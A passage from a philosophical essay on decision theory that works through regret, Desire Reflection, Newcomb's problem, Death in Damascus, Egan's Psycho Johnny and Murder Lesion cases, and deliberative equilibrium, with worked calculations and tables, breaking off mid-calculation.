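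value(accept) = £8 − 0.1 × £150 = −£7

value(decline) = £0 − 0.9 × £5 = −£4.50

She should now decline a bet that would gain her £8 on average. If her friend puts the bag away when she declines, she never finds out what she would have drawn, and declining is worth £0 instead of −£4.50. The result depends on her minding large regrets disproportionately. If her regret were proportional to the money she had missed, counting it would make accepting look even better.

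This calculation counts regret as a pain, like a headache, whether or not she ought to feel it. McQueen would say she shouldn't, because accepting is a justified decision even if she loses. If he could talk her out of the feeling, the £150 and the £5 would disappear from the calculation and she should take the bet.

Counting regret as lost utility wouldn't change what a follower of EDT asks the genie for. Suppose regretting the eggs would feel as bad as losing another 100 units of utility. The eggs would then be worth −110, still far better than −998.9 for the perfect life, so she would ask for the eggs anyway.

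## Is it irrational to make a choice one expects to regret?

A follower of EDT who is about to ask the genie for eggs can tell that she will soon wish she had asked for the perfect life. Even if the regret won't hurt, foreseeing it may be a sign that she is about to choose badly. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turns this idea into an argument against EDT. According to Piaf's maxim, which he names after Edith Piaf, the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", someone who decides rationally can't foresee that she will regret her decision.

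### From beliefs to desires

Arntzenius makes the maxim precise by adapting a principle about belief. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's confidence in something now should equal the confidence she expects to have in it later:

Belief Reflection: Cr₁(X) = E₁(Cr₂(X))

Cr₁ and Cr₂ are her credences at the earlier and later times. E₁ is her expectation at the earlier time, which is the average of the possible later values weighted by how likely she then thinks each one is. For example, if she thinks a medical test is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% confident that she is ill, she should be 60% confident now.

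Arntzenius proposes the same for Des, the strength of her desire for something, all things considered:

Desire Reflection: Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

The principle allows people's tastes to change. Someone may like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. She breaks the principle only if she now prefers a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that lunch.

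One argument for the principle is that people who break it may be open to exploitation. Suppose a juice stand will give a customer orange juice the day after tomorrow. Today she would pay 10 cents to change the order to coffee, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant could make 20 cents from her and still serve her orange juice. Philosophers call this a money pump. Arntzenius admits that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade. He still finds her preferences worrying, as one might worry about someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even if that person is shrewd enough not to lose money.

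Arntzenius's case against EDT needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which has the same formula but applies only when the later self differs from the earlier one in having learned something and updated her beliefs accordingly. He supports it with a more general version of the friend argument from Newcomb's problem. The friend starts with the same beliefs and utilities as the chooser and then learns more, but may pass on only advice. Arntzenius says that the chooser should surely take the advice, and that a better-informed future self deserves the same trust.

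Weak Desire Reflection is easier to accept than Piaf's maxim. Suppose $100 is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and the chooser may take one box or an envelope containing $60. If she values every dollar equally, she should take the envelope, because each box is worth only $50 on average. But she knows she will later learn which box held the $100 and see that it would have paid $40 more. Taken literally, the maxim seems to forbid the envelope. Desire Reflection allows it. She doesn't know which box will turn out to be better, so each is worth $50 to her now and $50 on average later, while the envelope is worth $60 at both times.

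In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) accepts Weak Desire Reflection but rejects the maxim. He imagines someone about to eat an extremely hot pepper when an expert tells her that she will regret it. She should listen, because the regret is evidence of what the pepper will do to her. But once she has taken that evidence into account and lowered her estimate of how good eating the pepper would be, the regret gives her no further reason to refuse. For Joyce, foreseen regret matters only if it changes what a person should now expect from an act.

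### Mary looks in the boxes

Arntzenius tests EDT on a small version of Newcomb's problem. One of Mary's boxes holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Counting dollars as utilities, EDT gives:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

So far Mary should take one box. Now suppose she types her choice into a computer, and a game-master will carry it out an hour later. In the meantime she sees what the boxes hold, but she is no longer certain what she typed. If the opaque box holds $10, taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $11. If it is empty, taking one box is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1. In either case she will prefer to have typed "both", because it is worth $1 more, and she could have worked this out before she typed.

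The table compares the values before and after Mary looks. It assumes she initially thinks she is equally likely to type either choice, so her unconditional probability for the $10 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

| | Before, under EDT | Before, under CDT | After seeing $10 | After seeing nothing | Average of the later values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both boxes | 2 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 6 |

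Under EDT, neither option's value matches the average of its later values, and the order of the two options reverses. Arntzenius takes no position on whether strengths of desire at different times share a common scale, but changing the scale can't restore the original order.

### Why EDT fails the test and CDT passes

EDT uses the probability of an outcome given an act, and Belief Reflection doesn't apply to probabilities of that kind. Let I stand for each thing Mary might see. Her present probability for an outcome O given an act A, and the one she should expect to have after looking, are:

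present: Σ P(I | A) × P(O | A and I)

expected later: Σ P(I) × P(O | A and I)

The two sums differ only in how they weight what she might see. The weights depend on the act in the first sum but not in the second, so the sums can have different values if the act is evidence about what she will see. For one-boxing and the $10, the first sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the second is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

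CDT uses unconditional probabilities. If p is Mary's probability that the box holds $10, taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 1. Looking in the box will change p to 1 or 0, but by Belief Reflection the average of these possible values is the p she has already. So each option's causal value now equals its expected causal value after she looks.

This works because each possible causal situation, together with an act, settles how much money Mary gets. A causal theorist who used only one broad situation, "the predictor has filled the boxes according to its forecast", would still need to know how likely the $10 was given each act, and so would get 9 and 2, as an evidentialist does, and fail the same test. Arntzenius concludes that causal theorists have a reason to describe situations in fine detail. If the world is partly a matter of chance, the situation and the act need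 only settle the chances of each outcome, as long as the new information concerns only the world before the act.

A theory can satisfy Weak Desire Reflection and still lead to terrible choices. Arntzenius imagines Harry, who is 90% confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If Harry divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is $1 better in both cases. He takes it and loses 70 cents on average. His values satisfy Weak Desire Reflection because he uses only plain probabilities, but he assigns them to the wrong set of possibilities.

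Arntzenius therefore adds that the situations should normally be ones the chooser expects to be uncorrelated with her acts. He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box do correlate with what people choose. An evidentialist will ask what justifies the exception, and the only possible justification is Weak Desire Reflection itself.

### Does Mary regret her choice, or only hope she made the other one?

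Mary's poor memory looks suspicious, since forgetting isn't a way of learning. Her uncertainty about what she typed matters because, if she were certain that she had typed "one box", the probability of anything given that she had typed "both" might be undefined. Arntzenius suggests two ways to avoid the forgetting. Mary could be unsure of her act at both times and learn only what the boxes hold. Or she could share a bank account with a woman called Rosie and have preferences about what Rosie does. The reversal occurs in both versions, so it doesn't depend on forgetting. In the second version, Mary has made no decision of her own, so it is harder to call her later preference a regret.

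Another objection is that expected utilities are for choosing, so assigning them to past acts makes no sense. Arntzenius replies that Mary still has beliefs and utilities, so the usual formula still produces a number. He adds that similar examples exist with future acts. He didn't use one because, if the chooser sees the contents before acting, EDT and CDT both tell her to take both boxes. He also allows that one might think of the later expected utilities as values for news about Mary's act.

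That concession matters to the philosopher Robert Williams (not Bernard Williams). In his short post *Regrets?* (2009), he imagines that he faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and can't remember what he did. Caring only about money, he hopes he took one box, because then he is probably rich. At breakfast he will find out what the boxes held, and whatever he learns, he will then hope he took both. His hopes break the reflection principle, yet he sees nothing wrong with them. The friend argument seems to apply equally well to hoping, since a better-informed friend could also advise him what to hope for. It therefore proves too much, unless the desires that guide action are special in some way.

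Wolfgang Schwarz criticises the principle more directly in *Desire Reflection*, a blog post from 2008. He distinguishes two principles. The one he accepts says that if you suppose you will later desire something to degree x, then on that supposition you should desire it to degree x now:

Des₁(X | Des₂(X) = x) = x

He argues that this follows from the matching principle for belief, provided that people change their minds only in response to evidence. Arntzenius's principle, which averages over the possible later desires, does not follow, because averaging works for probabilities but the value of an act isn't generally the plain average of its values given each thing one might learn.

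Schwarz's counterexample is a lottery with no predictor. Mary can buy a $1 ticket that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, she still has a 0.0001 chance of winning through an administrative error. Buying is worth $499 and not buying about 10 cents, so she should obviously buy. Later, unsure whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. Either way, she hopes she didn't buy one, because she would then have $1 more. Schwarz concludes that it is perfectly fine to do something even if one is certain to hope later that one didn't.

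Schwarz is right about hope, but a causal theorist needn't give up the averaging principle. If Mary learns that she won, she can infer that she almost certainly had a ticket and would almost certainly have won nothing without it. She may hope that she won through the error, but that is a hope about what actually happened. Regretting her choice is about what would have happened if she had chosen differently, and she doesn't judge that not buying would have been better.

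Mary's case with the two boxes is different. Whatever amount she sees, both boxes together hold $1 more than the opaque box alone, and she could have made this comparison before typing anything. On McQueen's account, people should reject regret that rests on facts they couldn't have known when they chose, but Mary's regret doesn't rest on what she saw in the box. If she accepts that regret as a criticism afterwards, she needs a reason for having ignored it beforehand.

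### When should one take a friend's advice?

An evidentialist can say that "take both" is good advice for someone who knows what the friend knows, but that the chooser doesn't know it. What the friend saw in the box "screens off" the act from the contents, so she can ignore the connection between choosing and being rich, while the chooser still has to consider it.

Ignoring such advice can look sensible, even though the friend's information is better in every respect. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, has an example of this, which Schwarz discusses in a later post, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle. Armour would greatly improve his chances of survival, so he should buy it. A time-traveller then offers to tell him whether he will survive. If he will die, the armour seems a waste of money, and if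 he will live, he seems not to need it. If the informed advice is "drink" either way, the soldier should not act on it in advance.

Schwarz doesn't accept that CDT would recommend drink whether the soldier learns that he will die or that he will live. Suppose he learns that he will die and decides to go without armour. He should then think it quite likely that he will die from a blow the armour would have stopped, so he can hardly be content with his decision. If he learns that he will live, he may be content to save his money, provided he doesn't mind injuries. Schwarz suspects that people who find Ahmed's reasoning intuitive are the same people who would take one box.

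Schwarz would like a proof that CDT always satisfies this sort of principle. Arntzenius's averaging result is such a proof for cases where the situation and the act together determine the outcome. Under CDT, the advantage of armour now is a weighted average of its advantage if the soldier hears that he will die and its advantage if he hears that he will live, so it can't be positive now and negative in both cases.

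This doesn't yet explain why anyone should care what the friend advises. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells base their argument for two-boxing on an option's actual value, meaning the value of the outcome that would result from choosing it. The chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the actual value of either option, but she knows that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. On this view, the friend's advice is worth having because the friend can see which option would leave the chooser better off. A friend who only reported which act would be the best news, given how things turned out, could tell the lottery winner to hope she had no ticket. According to *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Ahmed denies that any choice is objectively right in light of all the facts. If he is right, an evidentialist has less reason to defer to the friend.

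Schwarz also suggests an answer to Williams's question about what is special about action. Suppose that after Mary looks in the boxes, the game-master will let her change what she typed for 10 cents. If she typed "one box", she will pay to change it, because taking both boxes will then look $1 better. If the predictor forecasts her final choice, she ends up 10 cents worse off than if she had typed "both" at the start. Like the customer at the juice stand, she can foresee this and avoid the fee by typing "both". But she then has to give up the plan she likes best, which is to type "one box" and not change it. Hopes don't create this difficulty, because nobody has to carry them out.

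An evidentialist can reply that Mary's difficulty comes from being able to revise her choice after looking, and that she should arrange not to look, as the chooser described by Isaacs and Levinstein did by paying $1 to keep the box closed. Demands for consistency over time may also count against both theories. Another of Schwarz's posts, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, discusses the rule that one shouldn't choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. This rule supports taking both boxes. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this rule is also a reason to accept a matching rule for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to break.

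### Regret as soon as the choice is made

Mary's preference changes only after she looks in the boxes. In *An immediate regret principle*, a blog post of 26 August 2025, the philosopher Alexander Pruss considers regret that begins as soon as the chooser has decided. His principle is that a decision is irrational if simply learning that one has made it makes it rational to regret not having made a different one. Pruss argues that someone who decides to take one box regrets it at once, because she can see the money in the transparent box, while someone who decides to take both has nothing to regret. The principle therefore supports taking both.

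A consistent evidentialist probably wouldn't feel this regret. After deciding on one box, she still believes that people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty, so taking one box is still worth far more to her than taking both. Arntzenius makes the same point in a note, saying that an evidentialist won't regret her decision on making it if she learns only what she is going to do and her probabilities given the other act remain defined. To feel the regret Pruss describes, she has to hold the contents of the box fixed when she imagines taking both, as a causal theorist does. The principle by itself therefore gives a committed one-boxer little reason to change her mind. Mary's look in the boxes is more troubling for her, because afterwards EDT itself favours taking both.

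This defence sounds strange coming from the woman who wished for eggs, because she knows that she is the original and that a different wish wouldn't have made her somebody else.

Pruss doesn't fully trust his principle, because he found a case in which the chooser immediately regrets either option. He suggests a weaker version, under which learning that one has made a decision rationally never makes it rationally required to regret that decision. This version still implies that taking one box isn't rational, because otherwise someone could take one box rationally and then be rationally required to regret it. But it no longer shows that taking both boxes is rational, because Pruss thinks some decisions are neither rational nor irrational.

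### When the friend knows who is choosing

Suppose the friend learns from the genie's records whether the chooser is the original or a clone. In version A, the genie tortures its clones whatever they wish, so the friend would tell the original to wish for the perfect life and would tell a clone that the wish makes no difference. She would never recommend wishing for eggs. The chooser knows this without hearing from her, so the friend argument seems to favour the perfect life, just as it favours taking both boxes.

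In a footnote, Arntzenius sets aside problems that self-locating beliefs raise for both of his reflection principles, but these problems are serious here. The day before she meets the genie, the woman is sure that she is the original, because there is nobody else she could be. She also knows that she will be much less sure once she is standing in front of the genie. This predictable fall in her credence violates Belief Reflection, although she has made no mistake. A reader of Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* described a simpler failure. If the hurdles on a track are high today and will be low tomorrow, a runner will believe tomorrow that they are easy to clear, but that gives her no reason to believe it today. Schwarz agreed that the principle is nonsense for claims that can change from true to false.

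The trouble arises only if she compares her beliefs before the copying with her beliefs after it. Once she is in front of the genie, finding out who she is rules out some possibilities and leaves the others, as ordinary evidence does. The value a causal theorist gives the perfect life at that point is the average of the values she expects to give it once she finds out. The proof that CDT satisfies Weak Desire Reflection applies from that moment on, but not from the day before.

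It is also unclear whom the friend is trying to help. Arntzenius requires the friend to have the same utilities as the chooser, and the selfish chooser cares about whoever she turns out to be. Suppose one friend stands beside the original and another beside a clone, each wanting the best for the woman next to her. In version B, where a wish for eggs would spare a clone, the original's friend recommends the perfect life and the clone's friend recommends eggs. They could share everything they know about the genie and still disagree, because they are advising different people. In Newcomb's problem, two friends of the same person would have no reason to disagree once both had seen inside the box.

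So a friend's knowing more isn't always enough reason to follow her advice before hearing it. In version A the two friends don't conflict, and a chooser who cares only about herself can act on what they would say. A UDT follower who counts the clones' welfare will object that if everyone in her position acts on that advice, the genie will have made 999 clones to torture. Her ranking of the two plans stays the same whatever she learns, so she satisfies the formula for Desire Reflection, but only because she gives no weight to what the friend has found out.

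## What if every option will be regretted?

A causal theorist who takes both of Newcomb's boxes has nothing to regret, but in version B of the genie puzzle, where a wish for eggs would spare a clone, she regrets whichever wish she makes. Causal theorists have known about such cases since *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) turned an old story about Death into a decision problem.

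### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The terrified man rides to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. According to mroman42's *Death in Damascus*, a version of the story from a Somerset Maugham play appears at the front of John O'Hara's 1934 novel *Appointment in Samarra*, and the story is surely much older.

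In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death writes a city and a time in an appointment book weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. He also knows that he will die if and only if he is in that city at that time, and that his appointment is tomorrow.

Suppose survival is worth 1 to him and death 0, and the book is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses. Let a be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a, so under CDT:

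U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8a

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8a

If he becomes sure that he is going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9. If he becomes sure that he is staying in Damascus, the values swap. Whichever city he settles on, the other looks nine times as good.

A follower of EDT doesn't have this problem. Each city gives him a 10% chance of living, so he doesn't mind which he chooses. After choosing one, he still thinks the other would have been equally bad news.

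*An immediate regret principle* contains a version without Death or an extraordinary predictor. The chooser may take one of two opaque boxes. A predictor has put $1,000 in the box it expects her to leave, and it only has to be right more than half the time. If it is right 60% of the time, then as soon as she decides on box A, she thinks the money is 60% likely to be in box B, so box B looks better by $200. Plenty of people can guess a friend's choice that well, so the problem isn't science fiction. Pruss wondered whether the case shows that people sometimes have no rational option, but he was more inclined to give up his original principle about regret.

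### Ratifiable acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had a name for what these choosers lack. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once one is sure of doing it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal version of the condition as

U(A ‖ A) ≥ U(B ‖ A) for every alternative B

where U(B ‖ A) is the value she expects to give B once she has irrevocably decided on A.

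Taking both of Newcomb's boxes is ratifiable. If the predictor is 99% accurate, someone who is sure she will take both boxes gives that act a value of $11,000, against $10,000 for taking one. Taking one box isn't ratifiable for a causal theorist, because someone who is sure she will do it values it at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000. Neither the man in Damascus nor the chooser with Pruss's boxes has a ratifiable act. In version A of the genie puzzle, where the genie tortures its clones whatever they wish, wishing for the perfect life is ratifiable, but neither wish is ratifiable in version B.

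Joyce distinguishes two versions of the requirement that rational people choose only ratifiable acts. Under a strong "No Regrets" principle, nobody can rationally choose an act that she knows she will regret as soon as she has chosen it. The man in Damascus then can't choose rationally at all, even though he can't avoid choosing. Under a weak principle, choosing such an act is irrational only if she has an alternative that she wouldn't regret choosing. This rules out one-boxing and, in version A, the eggs, but it gives no guidance in Damascus or in version B.

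### Psycho Johnny

In Damascus both options are equally bad, so one might say that either will do. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases that are more awkward for CDT, because one option seems plainly wiser. Arntzenius adapts one of them in *No Regrets*. Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to press it, but not if he is a psychopath himself.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
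|---|---|---|
| Push the button | −100 | 10 |
| Don't push | 0 | 0 |

Johnny thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. But he also thinks that pushing the button would be strong evidence. Given that he pushes, he is 90% likely to be one, and given that he doesn't, he certainly isn't. CDT uses the plain probability:

U(push) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

Not pushing is worth 0, so he decides to push. Now he expects to push, and his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9:

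U(push) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

Arntzenius prints −80, a slip that doesn't affect his argument. Once Johnny decides to push, he wishes he had decided not to. But if he decides not to, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pushing looks better by 10.

The 8.9 depends on an odd combination of beliefs. If Johnny gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, and could only be one if he is going to push, his credence that he will push must be 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. He favours pushing only because he is nearly sure that he won't do it. If c is his credence that he will push, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9c, and

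U(push) = 10 − 99c

Egan concludes that Johnny should not press the button. Wedgwood agrees in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, because someone who presses it should be convinced that she is killing herself. Such cases are possible, because they only require someone with good reason to think that no one but a psychopath would press the button.

A causal theorist could instead borrow the tickle defence that Eells offered for EDT. Johnny can notice his murderous inclination before he acts on it, so perhaps he gets the bad news early enough to change his mind. Wedgwood doubts this would rescue CDT, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

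Arntzenius has no firm intuition about whether Johnny should push. Pushing would be evidence that Johnny is a psychopath but wouldn't make him one, and Arntzenius thinks the chooser in Newcomb's problem should ignore evidence of this kind. But it bothers him that Johnny will regret either decision as soon as he makes it, while a two-boxer remains content with hers.

### Deliberating by degrees

Arntzenius's remedy comes largely from the work of Brian Skyrms. Johnny shouldn't leap from "pushing looks better" to being sure that he will push. He should go through these steps:

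1. Work out the value of each act from his present beliefs.
2. Average these values, weighting each act by his credence that he will do it. The result is the value of the "status quo".
3. Become a little more confident that he will do an act that beats the status quo, and a little less confident about one that falls short of it.
4. Adjust his credence that he is a psychopath to match, and start again.

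He stops when further reflection gives him no reason to change his credences. This state is a deliberative equilibrium.

| Credence that he will push | Credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 5.05 |
| 10.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 18% | −9.8 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |

When Johnny thinks he is unlikely to push, he has a reason to lean towards it. When he thinks he is likely to push, he has a reason to lean away. The two acts are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, since 10 × 10/11 balances 100 × 1/11. His credence that he will push is then (1/11)/0.9, which is 10/99. (Arntzenius gives 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. At those values pushing is still worth 1, so Johnny would have a reason to keep going.)

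An equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and a small change in someone's credences makes only a small change in how she revises them. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous rule for revising credences leaves at least one set of them unchanged. There may be several equilibria, and Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational person would be in one with the highest value. He also thinks she wouldn't go through the earlier stages, because she would never have had the wrong credences. The step-by-step story is only a way to see that an equilibrium exists.

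For the man in Damascus, the equilibrium is a credence of one half in each city. If Death were an opponent choosing where to look and the man were choosing where to hide, both would also pick each city with probability one half. Skyrms explained this match by showing that if all the players in a game start with the same credences, treat one another's acts as independent, and know how each player revises those credences, then their deliberative equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

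Arntzenius tells Johnny how confident he should be that he will push the button, but not whether to push it. On this theory, rationality governs people's beliefs about their own acts, but neither act is more rational than the other. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, "to say the least".

He prefers it to the more natural suggestion that Johnny should use a chance device that pushes the button with a probability of 10/99. People hardly ever have such a device. If Johnny had one, he would face a different problem, with a separate option for every probability he could set.

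Joyce gives another reason why a device wouldn't help. Suppose neither Johnny's decision to use it nor its result is evidence about whether he is a psychopath. If he decides to use it, his credence that he is one stays at 1%, and pushing is still worth 8.9. A 10/99 chance of pushing is worth only about 0.9, so he would rather just push, and using the device isn't ratifiable either. The puzzle could also include a penalty for randomising, and Johnny might ignore the device when he saw the result. Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) argues that in many of Egan's cases Arntzenius's solution relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's solution.

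### Murder Lesion

Joyce also has the chooser deliberate until she reaches an equilibrium, but he draws a conclusion about what she may do. His example, Murder Lesion, is another of Egan's cases. The chooser is aiming a gun at King Alfred. If she kills him, his brother Manfred will begin a golden age. If she shoots and misses, Alfred will have her tortured. Of the people in her position, 30% have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so that they always miss. 70% of the people with the lesion shoot. Only 10% of those without it shoot, but they never miss.

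In the 2009 version, shooting is worth −10 if she has the lesion and 10 if she doesn't, and refraining is worth 0. So at first

U(shoot) = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4

Her credence that she will shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. Given that she shoots, the chance that she has the lesion is 0.21/0.28, or 75%, so once she is sure she will shoot, shooting is worth −5. Given that she refrains, the chance is only 12.5%, and shooting would have been worth 7.5.

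Egan held that CDT requires her to shoot and that refraining is the only rational option. Joyce rejects both claims. He thinks Egan wrongly treated the first calculation as an instruction. In his view, CDT commits her to evaluating her options by her present beliefs at every stage. She should act on an evaluation only if it meets two further conditions:

- Full Information: her beliefs take in all the evidence she already has that bears on what her acts would cause.
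- Belief in Rationality: she can accept the evaluation and still be confident that she will do whatever it ranks highest.

A doctor who hasn't yet read a patient's test results may reasonably judge, from what she knows so far, that surgery is best, but she shouldn't operate until she has read them. For the woman with the gun, the unread evidence is her own preference. When she notices that she favours shooting, she has evidence that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. The value of 4 leaves this evidence out. It also fails the other condition, because she can't keep that evaluation and be confident that she will follow it.

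A chooser facing Newcomb's boxes doesn't need to wait to learn what she is likely to do, because taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead of taking only one whatever she learns. This may be why causal theorists have often treated a person's beliefs about her own acts as irrelevant.

In Murder Lesion, only one evaluation meets both conditions. The chooser must think there is a 50% chance that she has the lesion, which makes shooting and refraining both worth 0. Her estimate of how likely she is to shoot then depends on how she revised her beliefs before reaching that 50%.

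| | At first | "Free" equilibrium | "Constrained" equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the lesion | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She will shoot | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| She has the lesion, given that she shoots | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| She has the lesion, given that she refrains | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

If she revises freely, she keeps her views about what shooting and refraining would reveal, and concludes that she is more inclined to shoot than most people, whether or not she has the lesion. If she accepts the constraint, she keeps the statistics about how often people with and without the lesion shoot, and assumes they apply to her as they do to anyone else. She then thinks that if she lacks the lesion, her chance of shooting is still only 10%, however strongly she feels inclined to shoot. Joyce associates free revision with the view that her will isn't bound by prior causes, and constrained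 revision with the view that she can be free even if her acts are partly effects of the lesion. He leans towards constrained revision but says he has no principled argument for it.

Once she is in equilibrium, she may shoot, refrain or toss a coin. She can choose one without judging it better than the others, as a shopper does when picking from identical tins of soup. A credence of 0.6 that she will shoot measures how strongly her motives incline her to shoot, but it doesn't make shooting the better act.

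### Choosing what one will regret

An equilibrium holds only while the chooser is undecided. Johnny can be 10.1% confident that he will push and see no reason to change, but he will regret whichever act he then chooses. If he pushes, his credence that he is a psychopath jumps to 90%, and he regrets pushing by 89. If he doesn't push, he regrets that by 10.

Arntzenius can reply that Johnny's decision is really the set of credences he ends up with, and that he doesn't regret them. This satisfies Piaf's maxim, but only by changing what counts as a decision. When Johnny is lying on the floor, he wishes he hadn't pushed the button.

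Joyce accepts that people can rationally choose acts they know they will regret, because in equilibrium they have already used any information the foreseen regret could give them. The numbers support him. In Johnny's equilibrium, pushing is worth 0. If he pushes, its value will fall to −89, and if he doesn't, its value will rise to 10. He can average these two later values using his credences about what he will do:

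10/99 × (−89) + 89/99 × 10 = 0

The average equals the present value, as Weak Desire Reflection requires. Johnny satisfied this principle even before he deliberated, when the average was 1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9. So the principle, which Arntzenius used against EDT, doesn't count against Johnny, although he breaks Piaf's maxim. He expects pushing to look bad later if he pushes and good if he doesn't, but on average he expects it to look as good as it does now.

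The friend argument also helps less here than it did with Newcomb's boxes, where the friend's advice was always the same. A friend who learns whether Johnny is a psychopath might recommend either act, so he can't take her advice before he hears it. A friend who learns only what he is going to do will always recommend the other act, but if he took that advice, he wouldn't do what she thought he would do.

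This makes Joyce's position consistent, but it doesn't account for Egan's intuition. Most people who think Johnny shouldn't push would be surprised to hear that he may if he has thought about it for long enough. Raising the stakes doesn't change this. If dying were worth −10,000 to Johnny, in equilibrium he would give himself about a 0.1% chance of being a psychopath and a slightly larger chance of pushing. He would be very unlikely to push, but if he did, he would be about 90% likely to die for a possible gain of 10, and on Joyce's view he would have done nothing irrational.

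### Taking the smaller regret

Wedgwood wants a theory that gives both the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and Egan's answer about the button. He starts from *The Lord of the Rings*, where Frodo wishes that his troubles had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf replies that people can decide only what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood takes this to mean that a chooser should compare her options within each situation she might be in, and ignore whether one situation is more pleasant than another. A one-boxer breaks this rule when she compares the million she would find in one situation with the thousand she would find in the other.

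When there are two options, the chooser takes the midpoint between their values in each situation as a benchmark and scores each option by how far its value is above or below it. She then averages each option's scores, weighting each situation by its probability given that she chooses that option, as a follower of EDT would.

If Johnny is a psychopath, the benchmark is −50, so pushing scores −50 and not pushing scores 50. If he isn't, the benchmark is 5, so pushing scores 5 and not pushing −5. Wedgwood treats pushing as conclusive evidence, which gives a total of −50 for pushing and −5 for not pushing. With Arntzenius's 90% the result is similar:

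Pushing: 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5

Not pushing: −5

So Johnny should not press the button. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $500 more than the benchmark in both situations and one-boxing pays $500 less, so the chooser should take both boxes.

Johnny's two scores are half of −89 and half of −10, where 89 and 10 are his two regrets. When someone has two options and will regret either, the rule is equivalent to choosing the one she will regret less. It uses the size of the regret to measure how much better the other option would have been, whereas economists' regret theory counts regret as a pain to avoid.

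This rule has some awkward results. In one of Wedgwood's examples, a very reliable predictor fills two boxes and the chooser may take one.

| | Left box holds | Right box holds |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects her to take Left | $100 | $120 |
| Predictor expects her to take Right | $1,000 | $500 |

If she takes Left, she almost certainly gets $100 and misses out on an extra $20. If she takes Right, she almost certainly gets $500 and misses out on an extra $500. The rule favours Left. Wedgwood accepts this result, but reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not.

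The rule runs into further trouble when there are more than two options. The obvious benchmark, the average value of everything the chooser could do, includes options such as giving all her money to a politician she despises. Enough dreadful options can lower the benchmarks so far that the rule ranks Right above Left, even though she would never choose any of the dreadful ones. Wedgwood suggests leaving out options she is virtually certain never to choose, and any that another option dominates. But a sensible third option can still change the ranking of the other two. In one of his cases, the rule favours A over B, B over C and C over A when only two of them are available. When all three are available, at least one of these preferences must change. Wedgwood thinks this is harmless, because someone with three options is in a different situation from someone with two.

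The rule can't help the man in Damascus, because he would regret either choice equally. Wedgwood allows in a note that this case may be truly paradoxical, and denies only that Egan's button case is.

### The genie's equilibrium

Version B of the genie puzzle is more like Johnny's problem than like the one in Damascus. Wishing for the perfect life corresponds to pushing the button. Compared with the eggs, it is better by 110 for the original and worse by 990 for a clone. Wishing for eggs corresponds to leaving the button alone, because it makes the chooser certain that she belongs to the group for whom the other wish would have been better. If q is her credence that she is a clone, the perfect life is ahead by

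110 × (1 − q) − 990 × q = 110 − 1,100q

The two wishes are equally good when q is 0.1. What this implies about originals depends on how she divides her credence among the people she might be. Let p be the chance that the original wishes for the perfect life, in which case the genie makes 999 clones.

Thirder: 999p / (1 + 999p) = 0.1, so p = 1/8,991, or about 0.00011

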